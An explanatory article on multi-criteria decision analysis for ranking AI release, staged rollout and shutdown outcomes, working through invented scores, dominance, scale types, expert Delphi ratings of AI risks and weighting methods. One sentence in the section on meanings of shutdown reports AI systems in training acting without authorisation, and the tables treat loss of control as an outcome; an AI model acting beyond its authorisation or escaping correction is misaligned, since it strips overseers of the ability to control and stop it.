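# Ranking the outcomes of AI deployment and shutdown by several conflicting criteria

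## What is ranked: options, outcomes and criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for choosing among courses of action when the chooser's objectives conflict. An analyst lists the courses of action, judges each one separately on every objective, and combines the judgements into an overall order. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, reduce the difficulty to how much of one objective the decision-maker will give up to gain a fixed amount of another. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Department for Communities and Local Government, 2009), a manual for British officials, credits their book on the subject, first published in 1976, with the first complete account of the method. Public bodies have since used MCDA on problems as different as export services and sites for nuclear waste.

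The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends MCDA when the criteria have no obvious common measure, several groups have a stake in the decision, and other approaches do not suit. Decisions about releasing or shutting down an AI system fit this description well. A developer with a capable new system has to consider the good and the harm it might do, and whether anyone could reverse the decision later, but these criteria have no shared unit. The people who would gain from a release are also not always the people who would bear its risks.

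Cost-benefit analysis, the main rival method, creates a common unit by putting a price on everything. *Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding techniques in the sustainability arena* (Gallazzi, Muratori and colleagues, 2025) criticises it on two grounds. First, the prices analysts obtain for health and life tend to rise with the income of the people they ask, so a harmful project looks cheaper in a poor neighbourhood. Second, the method adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them, so a project that gives one group 200 and costs another 100 ranks equal to one that gives each group 50. The first criticism doesn't apply to MCDA, which needs no prices, but the second does unless the criteria include how gains and losses are distributed. A table about AI could easily omit that criterion.

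The Department for Communities and Local Government concedes that MCDA cannot show that an action does more good than harm, so the top-ranked option might still be worse than doing nothing. That is a good reason to include "do not release" as a separate row in any table about AI. For public spending, British policy allows officials to use MCDA to narrow a long list of options, but requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the short list.

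By January 2024, *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) had described weighted scoring as one of five ways to settle conflicts in the design of an AI system, such as between a model's accuracy and how well people can explain its results. It also noted that a quality such as egalitarianism is hard to express as a precise number. Decisions about whether to release or shut down a system raise the same difficulty, with more at stake.

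### Three meanings of shutdown

People use "shutdown" for three different acts, and a table that does not say which one it means is hard to score.

An operator can withdraw a system that people already use. OpenAI closed its video-sharing platform, Sora, in March 2026, and *The AI graveyard* (Forristal) mentions high operating costs and difficulty keeping users, neither of which has much to do with safety. A third party can also partly withdraw a system. Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie from its App Store worldwide after journalists found that its characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). But Apple only distributes the app, which the Shanghai company MiniMax operates, and Talkie also has a website.

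A developer can halt a release or a training run. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, after internal tests showed that it fell short of safety standards, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Withholding a release leaves the developer with a trained model, whereas stopping a training run means that nobody has the finished model. A developer can also restrict how training proceeds without stopping it. In October 2026 Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Hacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would train its most advanced AI without internet access, after systems in training had acted without authorisation.

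Governments can halt frontier development (work on systems at or beyond the limit of current capability) by law or treaty. If a single firm holds back a model, a competitor may soon release something similar, leaving the world no safer. A government halt also binds competitors, as far as the government can enforce it, but it gives up the benefits of every system they would have built.

Withdrawing a system already in use would score differently from withholding one before release. Withdrawal takes away a benefit that people may have come to rely on, and it cannot undo harm the system has already done. Withholding forgoes a benefit that nobody has had yet, and the developer can still release the model later. In the example below, "shutdown" means that a developer holds back a finished system before release.

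### Options and the outcomes that may follow

An *option* is something a decision-maker can do, such as releasing an AI system widely, rolling it out in stages or shutting it down. An *outcome* is a state of the world that may follow from an option, and one option can lead to several outcomes. A *criterion*, which many texts call an attribute, is one respect in which the decision-maker judges outcomes.

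Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, represents an outcome as a list of levels on n criteria, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the level the outcome reaches on criterion i. Each option j has a probability distribution pⱼ(x), which gives the probability of each outcome if that option is chosen.

Most practical guides to MCDA discuss ranking options and hardly mention outcomes, which they can do because they treat each option as if it had one known result. If the result of each proposed road is certain, such as ten minutes saved and a wood destroyed, then ranking the results also ranks the roads. The Government Analysis Function states that its formulas describe preferences under certainty and do not capture attitudes to risk. Decision theorists call such a formula a *value function*, whereas a *utility function* also ranks gambles over outcomes.

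For AI, the table needs a row for each outcome rather than each option, because a wide release may go well or end in disaster, and the decision-maker does not get to choose which. A single safety score for "release widely" would blend the two cases, and a reader could no longer distinguish a system that is always fairly safe from one that is usually very safe but occasionally catastrophic.

The ranking uses scores and weights. A *score* states how good an outcome is on one criterion, here from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). A *weight* fixes how much a change on one criterion counts against a change on another. The Government Analysis Function wants subject experts to judge how well each option performs and a separate group of "decision stakeholders" to supply the preferences. An evaluation team can measure how often an AI system causes harm in tests, but it can't determine by testing how much benefit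 would make up for that harm.

### The running example

The scores in the table below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real system. Safety means the absence of serious harm, benefit means what users and the public gain, and reversibility means how far people could later undo the result.

| Outcome | Option it follows from | Safety | Benefit | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
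| A: wide release that works | Release widely | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| B: wide release that ends in loss of control | Release widely | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C: staged rollout that works | Roll out in stages | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| D: staged rollout with a contained incident | Roll out in stages | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| E: shutdown | Shut down | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. In a contained incident, the system does some harm, but its operators limit the damage. The table lists only one outcome for shutdown to keep the table small, but shutdown could lead to several, including one in which a competitor releases a similar system.

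The choice of columns matters as much as the entries. Forristal lists cost among Sora's troubles, but the table has no column for it because the Government Analysis Function tells analysts to assess the cost of options separately from the criteria. A company deciding about its own product might well want to add one.

### What dominance settles

Some comparisons need no weights. One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A dominates B because it scores 80 against 0 on safety, 100 against 30 on benefit and 20 against 0 on reversibility. C dominates D in the same way. C and D also dominate B, so B is worse than every outcome that follows from a release.

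Dominance leaves A, C and E unranked. A is best on benefit and worst of the three on reversibility, E is the reverse, and C lies between them on all three criteria. Anyone ranking them has to decide how much safety and reversibility to give up for a given gain in benefit.

Shutdown (E) does not dominate even loss of control (B). E scores 100 points higher than B on both safety and reversibility, but B scores 30 on benefit and E scores 0, and one lower score is enough to block dominance. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's appraisal guide, has a similar pair in its worked example. Its option B scores 0 on three of the four criteria, but its option D does not dominate it, because D scores 0 on the remaining criterion and B scores 20.

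The only reason E does not dominate B is that B scores 30 for benefit, a judgement of what people gained from the system before they lost control of it. Someone could fairly object that such gains would not last and that B should score 0, in which case E would dominate B.

Dominance also has different implications for outcomes than for options. The Department for Communities and Local Government explains that a dominated option cannot be the single best one, so an analyst who wants one winner can remove it, provided that the scores are accurate and the better option stays available. The analyst cannot remove B for this reason, because A and B are both ways a wide release may turn out, and a decision-maker cannot choose one over the other. B has to stay in the table because, although it is the worst row, it is possibly the one that matters most to the decision.

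### A first ranking by weighted sum

To order A, C and E the analyst needs a rule that trades one criterion against another. The standard one is the *weighted sum*:

V(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is the score of outcome x on criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The rule is *compensatory*, meaning that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. It is valid only under *preferential independence*, which means that the trade-offs among some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others.

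Suppose that safety has a weight of 0.5, benefit 0.3 and reversibility 0.2. Like the scores, these weights are inventions, and a real analysis would have to get them from the people whose preferences are to count. For C the sum is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 45 + 18 + 14 = 77. The same arithmetic for every row gives the first ranking:

| Rank | Outcome | Points from safety | Points from benefit | Points from reversibility | Weighted sum |
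|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: staged rollout that works | 45 | 18 | 14 | 77 |
| 2 | A: wide release that works | 40 | 30 | 4 | 74 |
| 3 | E: shutdown | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| 4 | D: staged rollout with a contained incident | 30 | 12 | 12 | 54 |
| 5 | B: wide release that ends in loss of control | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

C leads A by 3 points. It gains 5 points on safety and 10 on reversibility, but loses 12 on benefit. The order of the top two therefore depends on whether C's large advantage in reversibility, which has a low weight, counts for more than A's large advantage in benefit, which has a somewhat higher weight. Shutdown comes third, although it has perfect scores on two criteria that together carry 70 per cent of the weight. Its 0 for benefit puts it 18 points behind C on that criterion, and it recovers only 11 on the others.

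A stays above B and C stays above D as long as every weight is positive, because the higher-ranked outcome in each pair is better on every criterion. The order of E and B depends on the weights, and B would overtake E if benefit took more than 10/13 of the total weight, about 77 per cent. The formula allows such weights, though few people would defend them for a case of lost control.

The formula also does not detect mistakes in its inputs. In the worked example of *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, option C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next, with no explanation. The guide then changes the weights to show that C can overtake A, by 83 to 82.5. With the original 40, C would have reached only 75 and stayed behind A. A 3-point lead in an invented table is at least as suspect as this result.

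Even a ranking without errors would not be enough to choose an option. The score of 77 is for a staged rollout that works, and a decision-maker can order a staged rollout but cannot guarantee that it will work. Choosing among the three options also requires the probability of each outcome. The Department for Communities and Local Government treats the choice as a separate stage because it holds that no formal technique can include every judgement a decision needs, such as how the world will change. The order C, A, E, D, B is therefore a starting point, and each later step tests it, beginning with the scores.

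## Subjective scores and what they can support

The first ranking placed C, the staged rollout that works, only 3 points ahead of A, the wide release that works. Safety scores carry half the weight in that ranking, and in a real analysis they would often begin as opinions. Two evaluators who both think a wide release is "fairly safe" might score it 80 and 70. Whether that difference matters depends on how they converted their opinions into numbers and how those numbers are used in the formula.

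### From a judgement to a number

Some criteria have a *natural scale*, a quantity that people already count or measure. An analyst could measure safety by the number of serious incidents per million conversations, and reversibility by the hours an operator needs to withdraw the system. Other people can check these figures, but the analyst still has to convert them into scores. Suppose 100 incidents per million scores 0 and no incidents scores 100. Fifty incidents need not score 50. To find the count that does, the analyst asks the decision-maker which count x would make a drop from 100 to x as welcome as a drop from x to 0. If the answer is 20, then 20 incidents scores 50. Asking the same question about the ranges from 100 to 20 and from 20 to 0 gives the counts that score 25 and 75.

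Much of what matters about AI can't be counted directly, so the analyst can build a *constructed scale* by describing each of several levels. For reversibility, 100 might mean that the developer has released nothing; 70, that the operator can withdraw the system within a day and users can return to other tools; 20, that businesses depend on the system and withdrawal would take months; and 0, that nobody can withdraw it. These invented levels match the reversibility scores of E, C, A and B. Two evaluators may still disagree about which description fits an outcome, but they can see what they disagree about.

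*Direct rating* is quicker. The evaluator fixes two anchors and scores everything else between them by judgement. If B (loss of control) is the 0 for safety and E (shutdown) is the 100, then a score of 80 for A means that the step from B up to A is worth four times the step from A up to E. With a score of 70, the ratio would be seven to three, and few people could say with confidence which ratio they believe.

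The anchors are also questionable. Taken literally, A's 80 means that a wide release that works does a fifth as much harm as one that ends in loss of control, which hardly anyone believes. If loss of control is a hundred times as bad, A should score 99 and C, with half of A's harm, should score 99.5. With the weights unchanged, A would then total 83.5 and C 81.75, so A would take the lead. But the weight on safety should arguably rise too, because it applies to the whole distance from 0 to 100, so the scores and the weights have to be set together.

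When no single evaluator knows enough, an analyst can ask a panel. The standard procedure is the *Delphi method*, which Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, trace to the research organisation RAND in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Three rounds typically take three to four months. The experts still need a scale, and the kind of scale determines what anyone can do with their answers.

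### What adding scores assumes

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. "Very safe" ranks above "fairly safe", but the size of the gap is unspecified. On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in degrees Celsius. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another, as with deaths or money.

The weighted sum needs interval scales. It treats a rise in safety from 60 to 70 as worth exactly as much as a rise from 80 to 90, since each adds 5 points to the total. It does not need ratio scales, and a safety score of 80 does not mean "twice as safe as 40", because 0 only marks the bottom of the scale. An analyst can replace the scores on criterion i with

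v′ᵢ = aᵢvᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ > 0,

without changing the ranking, provided that the analyst also divides the weight wᵢ by aᵢ. The constant bᵢ then adds the same amount to every total, and the new weight cancels the multiplication.

With ordinal scores, any set of numbers that keeps the order is as good as any other, and no adjustment to the weights can make up for the difference between sets. In the running example, suppose the evaluators know only the order of the five outcomes on each criterion. They could score the outcomes from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best, or they could give the best 10 instead of 5 to set it apart. The weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

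| Numbers used | Total for A | Total for C | Total for E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 0 to 100 | 74 | 77 | 70 | C, A, E |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | C, E, A |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | E, A, C |

For each criterion (safety, benefit and reversibility), the outcomes are in the same order in all three rows. The winner differs because each row has different gaps between the ranks, and the evaluators had no opinion about the size of those gaps.

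### How large an error changes the order

A smaller change is enough to alter the first ranking. If A's safety score drops from 80 to 70, its total falls from 74 to 69, and shutdown (E), with a total of 70, moves from third place to second. This happens even though the order on safety is still E, C, A, D, B.

If an evaluator can say only that a wide release (A) is safer than a contained incident (D) and less safe than a staged rollout (C), A's safety score could be anywhere between D's 60 and C's 90, and its total anywhere between 64 and 79. A ranks first overall if its safety score is above 86, second if it is between 72 and 86, and third if it is below 72. The order on safety therefore doesn't determine A's overall rank.

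Safety has a weight of 0.5, so an error of 10 points in one safety score changes that outcome's total by 5. That is more than the 3 points between C and A or the 4 between A and E, but less than the 7 between C and E. The safety score of the successful staged rollout (C) would have to fall from 90 to below 76 for shutdown (E) to overtake it.

A scoring error matters less when it affects all the outcomes equally. An evaluator who scores A, C and E 10 points too high adds 5 to all three totals and doesn't change their order. Errors that affect one outcome more than another can change the order, and they are likely when the evaluator knows some outcomes much better than others. For example, people have seen many wide releases but very few shutdowns of a finished frontier system.

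### Expert ratings of 24 AI risks

Scoring AI harms by expert panel takes a lot of care, as the largest recent attempt shows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. For 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, the experts judged how severe the harm could be over five years, how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and who was responsible for dealing with it. They also chose the three risks that concerned them most. On all but this last question, they answered only on subjects they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

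To rate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A rubric described every level for ten areas of harm. "Substantial" physical harm, for example, meant 1 to 99 casualties, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. The catastrophic level for financial loss began at $100 billion. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" future with no additional AI-specific safeguards and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

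These are the five risks that Saeri and colleagues list as most severe under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
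| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. Pragmatic safeguards lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but the chance of catastrophic harm stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and did not fall below 5 per cent for any. These figures are the panel's judgements, and they may be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and some panel members nominated themselves, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to join.

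The mean severity column is weaker evidence than the probability column because it averages ordinal levels. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, since (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Yet the first kills fewer than a hundred people, while the second has a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a million. The three risks tied at a mean of 3.49 also differ in their probability of catastrophe, which ranges from 16.6 to 21.5 per cent. Collecting whole distributions avoided part of this problem, because readers can ignore the mean and look directly at the catastrophic end.

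#### Agreement and movement

The study rated vulnerability and responsibility on ordinary five-point scales. It counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers lay within one point of the median and a majority chose the median itself. (The methods section defines that majority as more than 60 per cent, a supplement as more than 50.) Where the median answer on a group's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of ratings reached consensus, compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of that gap, because experts who consider a group extremely vulnerable must all choose the top rating, even if they disagree about how extreme its vulnerability is.

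Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity, and the experts disagreed most about how probable catastrophe was. Their comments suggest that this was because they expected different futures. On the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, one expert expected that by 2030 models would complete software tasks that take 40 to 80 hours on their own, and thought catastrophe quite likely without further safeguards. Another expected many narrow systems that would each cause smaller damage. An average of their answers would represent neither expert's view.

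Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and anonymous comments and could change their own answers. After reading the comments, one expert raised the rating for education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly", while another, who was rating unreliable AI systems, kept the original view. The survey was pre-filled with earlier answers, which saved the experts work but made keeping a rating easier than changing it.

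#### What the ratings could contribute

An analyst filling in the running example could borrow this study's described levels, which would make a better safety scale than "fairly safe", and its distributions, which show how uncertain informed people are. But the experts rated risks across the whole world, and no row in the running table corresponds to "competitive dynamics" or "false information". They also did not rate benefit or reversibility, and neither of the study's two scenarios is a shutdown or a staged rollout.

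The analyst cannot add up the 18 probabilities to get an overall chance of disaster, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could count under several of them. The experts also ranked their top concerns somewhat differently from how they rated severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity.

One expert asked whether harm meant all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it, a question that affects every safety score in this field. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients and so keeps them from transplants. The alternative, an expensive blood test, might never reach those patients. In the running example, shutdown scores 100 on safety because a withheld system harms nobody. That score is too high if safety covers harm from every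 cause and the system would have prevented some of it, for instance by catching diseases that doctors miss.

### Risk matrices and the attempts to repair them

Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead of numerical scores. This is a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of a frequency category and a severity category. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10 per cent. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one. Two users may give the same risk opposite ratings, because assigning a category takes judgement.

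His harshest finding is that a matrix can do worse than random choice when more severe hazards are less frequent. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it, and that the size of a risk is their product. A hazard with 0.4 on each is rated low on both, and its risk is 0.16. A hazard with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 gets a higher priority because its severity is rated high, but its risk is only 0.065. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, every hazard with one high rating is a smaller risk than every hazard with two low ratings, so the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of an American military standard that produces this kind of reversal for fuel leaks.

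AI harms plausibly fit this pattern, with frequent minor failures and rare catastrophes. A weighted table has the same problem with coarse categories as a risk matrix if its scores were converted from verbal ratings. If five categories cover 20 points each, two outcomes in the same category can differ by almost 20 points on safety, and so by almost 10 points in their totals. That is more than any gap between the totals of A, C and E.

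Describing each level of a scale leaves less room for interpretation, but the descriptions are hard to write. Six experts who tried out Saeri and colleagues' rubric objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophic financial loss. Raising the threshold to $100 billion left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, which the rubric puts at the same level as one million deaths, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

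Another repair is to replace each point score with a range. If every safety score in the running example could be wrong by 10 points, within the limits of 0 and 100, and the other scores are exact, the totals become:

| Outcome | Safety score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| C: staged rollout that works | 80 to 100 | 72 to 82 |
| A: wide release that works | 70 to 90 | 69 to 79 |
| E: shutdown | 90 to 100 | 65 to 70 |
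| D: staged rollout with a contained incident | 50 to 70 | 49 to 59 |
| B: wide release that ends in loss of control | 0 to 10 | 9 to 14 |

C still ranks above E because its lowest total is higher than E's highest, and D and B keep the last two places. A could come first, second or third. If the benefit and reversibility scores can also be wrong by 10 points, C ranges from 67 to 87 and E from 63 to 73, so the order of C and E is also uncertain. Reporting this uncertainty reflects what the evaluators know better than a single ranking would.

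Ranges do not show whether the evaluators are unsure or disagree, which is a reason to report disagreement separately. If one evaluator gives A 90 for safety and another gives it 70, A's total is 79 with the higher score, which ranks it first, and 69 with the lower score, which ranks it third. Averaging the two safety scores to 80 gives A a total of 74 and ranks it second, where neither evaluator placed it. A decision-maker would learn more from the two rankings and the reasons behind them than from the average.

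### Language models as scorers

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so several research groups have tried using language models instead. In *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025), a model scores every alternative on every criterion from 1 to 9, and a weighted sum then ranks the alternatives. *One for All* (2025) tested open and commercial models on several multi-criteria tasks and found that further training on a small amount of data greatly narrowed the differences between the models. *CritLens* (2026) objects that such work tends to assume the model's output is good enough to use directly, and proposes that people check and correct it.

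Some evidence supports treating subjective scores with caution. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which compares items in pairs, anyone who rates A twice as good as C and C three times as good as E should rate A six times as good as E. *Doc2AHP* (2026) reports that averaged comparisons from a panel of language models frequently fail the standard test for this consistency. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) examined an earlier step, the choice of criteria. With the model Qwen2.5, a team of AI agents with separate roles came closest to human annotators' criteria in 38 of 75 cases, but another language model judged the matches.

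The strongest numerical results come from Lorenz and Fritz, who ran the Delphi method with language models as the experts. To test the estimates against known answers, they used published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts, all run on the same model, to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents and tasks. Estimates from panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other results.

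The models' estimates depended heavily on the agents' identities. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. The models' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. An analyst who used a model's ranges in the range table above would probably understate the uncertainty.

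Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, and the models agreed with the humans on most quantities. The largest gaps appeared in long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain. In a study of ransomware, the researchers traced a persistent gap to an ambiguous question, and the answers became consistent once they reworded it.

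These tests concern probabilities and success rates, which are facts even when nobody can observe them directly. A model that estimates them well could help with the factual part of a safety score, such as how often a staged rollout leads to an incident. Whether that incident should score 60 or 40 depends on how much the people affected mind the harm, and a benchmark has no correct answer for checking that judgment.

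## Choosing the weights

The first ranking put C, the staged rollout that works, ahead of A, the wide release that works, and E, shutdown, but other weights put A or E first without any change to the scores:

| Weights (safety / benefit / reversibility) | Total for A | Total for C | Total for E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 74 | 77 | 70 | C |
| 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 86 | 70 | 40 | A |
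| 0.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 64 | 81 | 90 | E |

Each of these sets is plausible. The second might suit someone who thinks a successful release would save many lives, and the third might suit someone who doubts that anyone could repair a mistake.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

The weights in a weighted sum set the value trade-offs between criteria, though people tend to read them as measures of general importance. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for benefit, gaining one point of safety makes up for losing 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 points of benefit. The 10 points of safety by which C beats A are therefore worth about 17 points of benefit.

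A criterion's weight has meaning only once someone has fixed the two ends of its scale, because they determine how much difference a point represents. The Department for Communities and Local Government illustrates this with a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but every model on the shortlist toasts well, so the family gives evenness a weight of only 15 out of 100 and gives 30 to price, which varies by £12. Similarly, if every outcome in a table were almost equally safe, even someone who cared about safety above all else should give it little weight there.

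The Government Analysis Function warns that inexperienced analysts often ask people to weight criteria by name alone. Someone asked to weight "safety" and "benefit" without seeing the range of outcomes on each will probably give safety a high number, and the analyst can't tell how much harm that person had in mind.

### Swing weighting

The standard remedy is *swing weighting*, in which people compare the improvement from the bottom to the top of each scale. In the running example it would go like this:

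1. The analyst describes both ends of each scale. Safety runs from loss of control to no harm, benefit from nothing to everything a successful wide release would bring, and reversibility from a result nobody can undo to a system nobody has released.
2. The decision-maker imagines an outcome that is at the bottom of all three scales and picks the one criterion to raise to the top first. Suppose it is safety. That swing gets a rating of 100.
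3. The decision-maker rates the other swings against it, say 60 for benefit and 40 for reversibility.
4. The analyst divides each rating by their sum, 200, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The decision-maker can check the ratings by looking at what they imply. Because 60 and 40 add up to 100, an outcome with perfect safety but no benefit or reversibility should be as good as one that has full benefit and full reversibility but causes the harm of a loss of control. A decision-maker who finds that unacceptable should raise the rating for safety.

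When a group chooses the weights, the Department for Communities and Local Government recommends that each participant first write down a rating without discussion. The participants then reveal their ratings, and those who gave the highest and lowest explain their reasons. After a discussion, a smaller group sets the weight.

Swing weighting makes people judge extreme combinations, as the check above shows, and some of these hardly make sense, such as a loss of control that people can fully undo. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, raise this objection and propose comparing small changes from a realistic starting point instead. They also let the expert give a range rather than an exact number. They studied an invasive crayfish found in Sweden and compared six possible responses on ecological impact, how long the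 impact would last, feasibility and cost. The expert judged a one-level worsening in ecological impact to be between 35 and 60 per cent as bad as a two-level worsening in feasibility.

Even with these loose bounds and wide bounds on the probabilities, the analysis ruled out two of the six responses. A closer look at particular probabilities ruled out a third response. The test was small, with one of the paper's authors as the only expert, and Sahlin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the procedure would work in practice.

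Bounds would also help in the running example. Suppose the decision-maker rates the safety swing at 100, benefit between 50 and 80, and reversibility between 30 and 50. C then beats E for every combination of weights in these ranges, so shutdown cannot come first. The bounds don't determine the order of A and C, because C wins if benefit and reversibility are both 50, while A wins if benefit is 80 and reversibility is 30.

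### The range error

Suppose an analyst deletes B, the wide release that ends in loss of control, from the table after judging it too unlikely to keep. The analyst then rescales each criterion so that the worst remaining score becomes 0 and the best becomes 100. The new safety scale covers only the old scores from 60 (D) to 100 (E), and the new reversibility scale covers those from 20 (A) to 100 (E). The benefit scale still covers 0 to 100.

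| Outcome | Safety | Benefit | Reversibility | Total, old weights | Total, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide release that works | 50 | 100 | 0 | 55 | 60.6 |
| C: staged rollout that works | 75 | 60 | 62.5 | 68 | 65.2 |
| D: staged rollout with a contained incident | 0 | 40 | 50 | 22 | 30.3 |
| E: shutdown | 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 54.5 |

Keeping the old weights moves shutdown from third place to first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The weight of 0.5 was the value of going from loss of control to no harm. After the deletion, it applies to the shorter distance from a contained incident to no harm, so each original point of safety counts two and a half times as much. This is the *range error*: keeping a weight after changing the range it belongs to. The change in order comes from this arithmetic mistake, though it can look like rank reversal, in which two alternatives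 change order because another is removed.

To correct the weights, the analyst multiplies each one by the share of its criterion's old range that remains. That gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for safety, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for benefit and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for reversibility. Dividing by their sum, 0.66, gives new weights of about 0.30, 0.45 and 0.24, which restore the order C, A, E, D. Safety now has a lower weight than benefit, which would look careless to anyone who thought the weights measured importance.

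An analyst can avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scale independently of the options in the table. The Government Analysis Function calls this a *global scale*, as opposed to a *local scale*, whose ends are the best and worst of those options. If 0 for safety always means loss of control, deleting B doesn't change the other scores or the weights.

### Weights from a ranking of the criteria

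Some people can rank the swings but not put numbers on them. The Government Analysis Function notes that people give highly repeatable answers when they put things in order, and less repeatable ones when they rate how strongly they prefer something. Several formulas turn a ranking into weights. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, built a simplified method on *rank-order centroid* weights. With n criteria, the one in position k gets

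wₖ = (1/n)(1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n).

If the order is safety, benefit, reversibility, the weights are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, or about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

The formula averages all the weights that the ranking allows. These weights form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and their average is the centroid, which is the mean of the three corners. In the running example, E wins at the first corner, A at the second and C at the third, so any of the three can win under the same ranking of the criteria. At the centroid, C beats A by only 79.4 to 78.9. A simpler formula, rank-sum, gives the criteria weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and A and C tie at 76.7. If the decision-maker swaps benefit and reversibility in the order, shutdown comes first under the centroid weights, with 88.9 against 81.1 for C.

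*Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998), a simulation study, compared weights calculated from a ranking of the criteria with weights from numerical ratings that contained random error. The ratings did better when the error was small or moderate, and the two were tied when it was large. Both did much better than equal weights, and the centroid formula did better than rank-sum. *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* qualifies this result. Centroid weights are a good substitute if people would otherwise have divided a fixed number of points among the criteria, but they are not the best one if people would have rated each swing freely and the analyst had then normalised the ratings, as is usual in swing weighting.

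### Pairwise comparison and its consistency check

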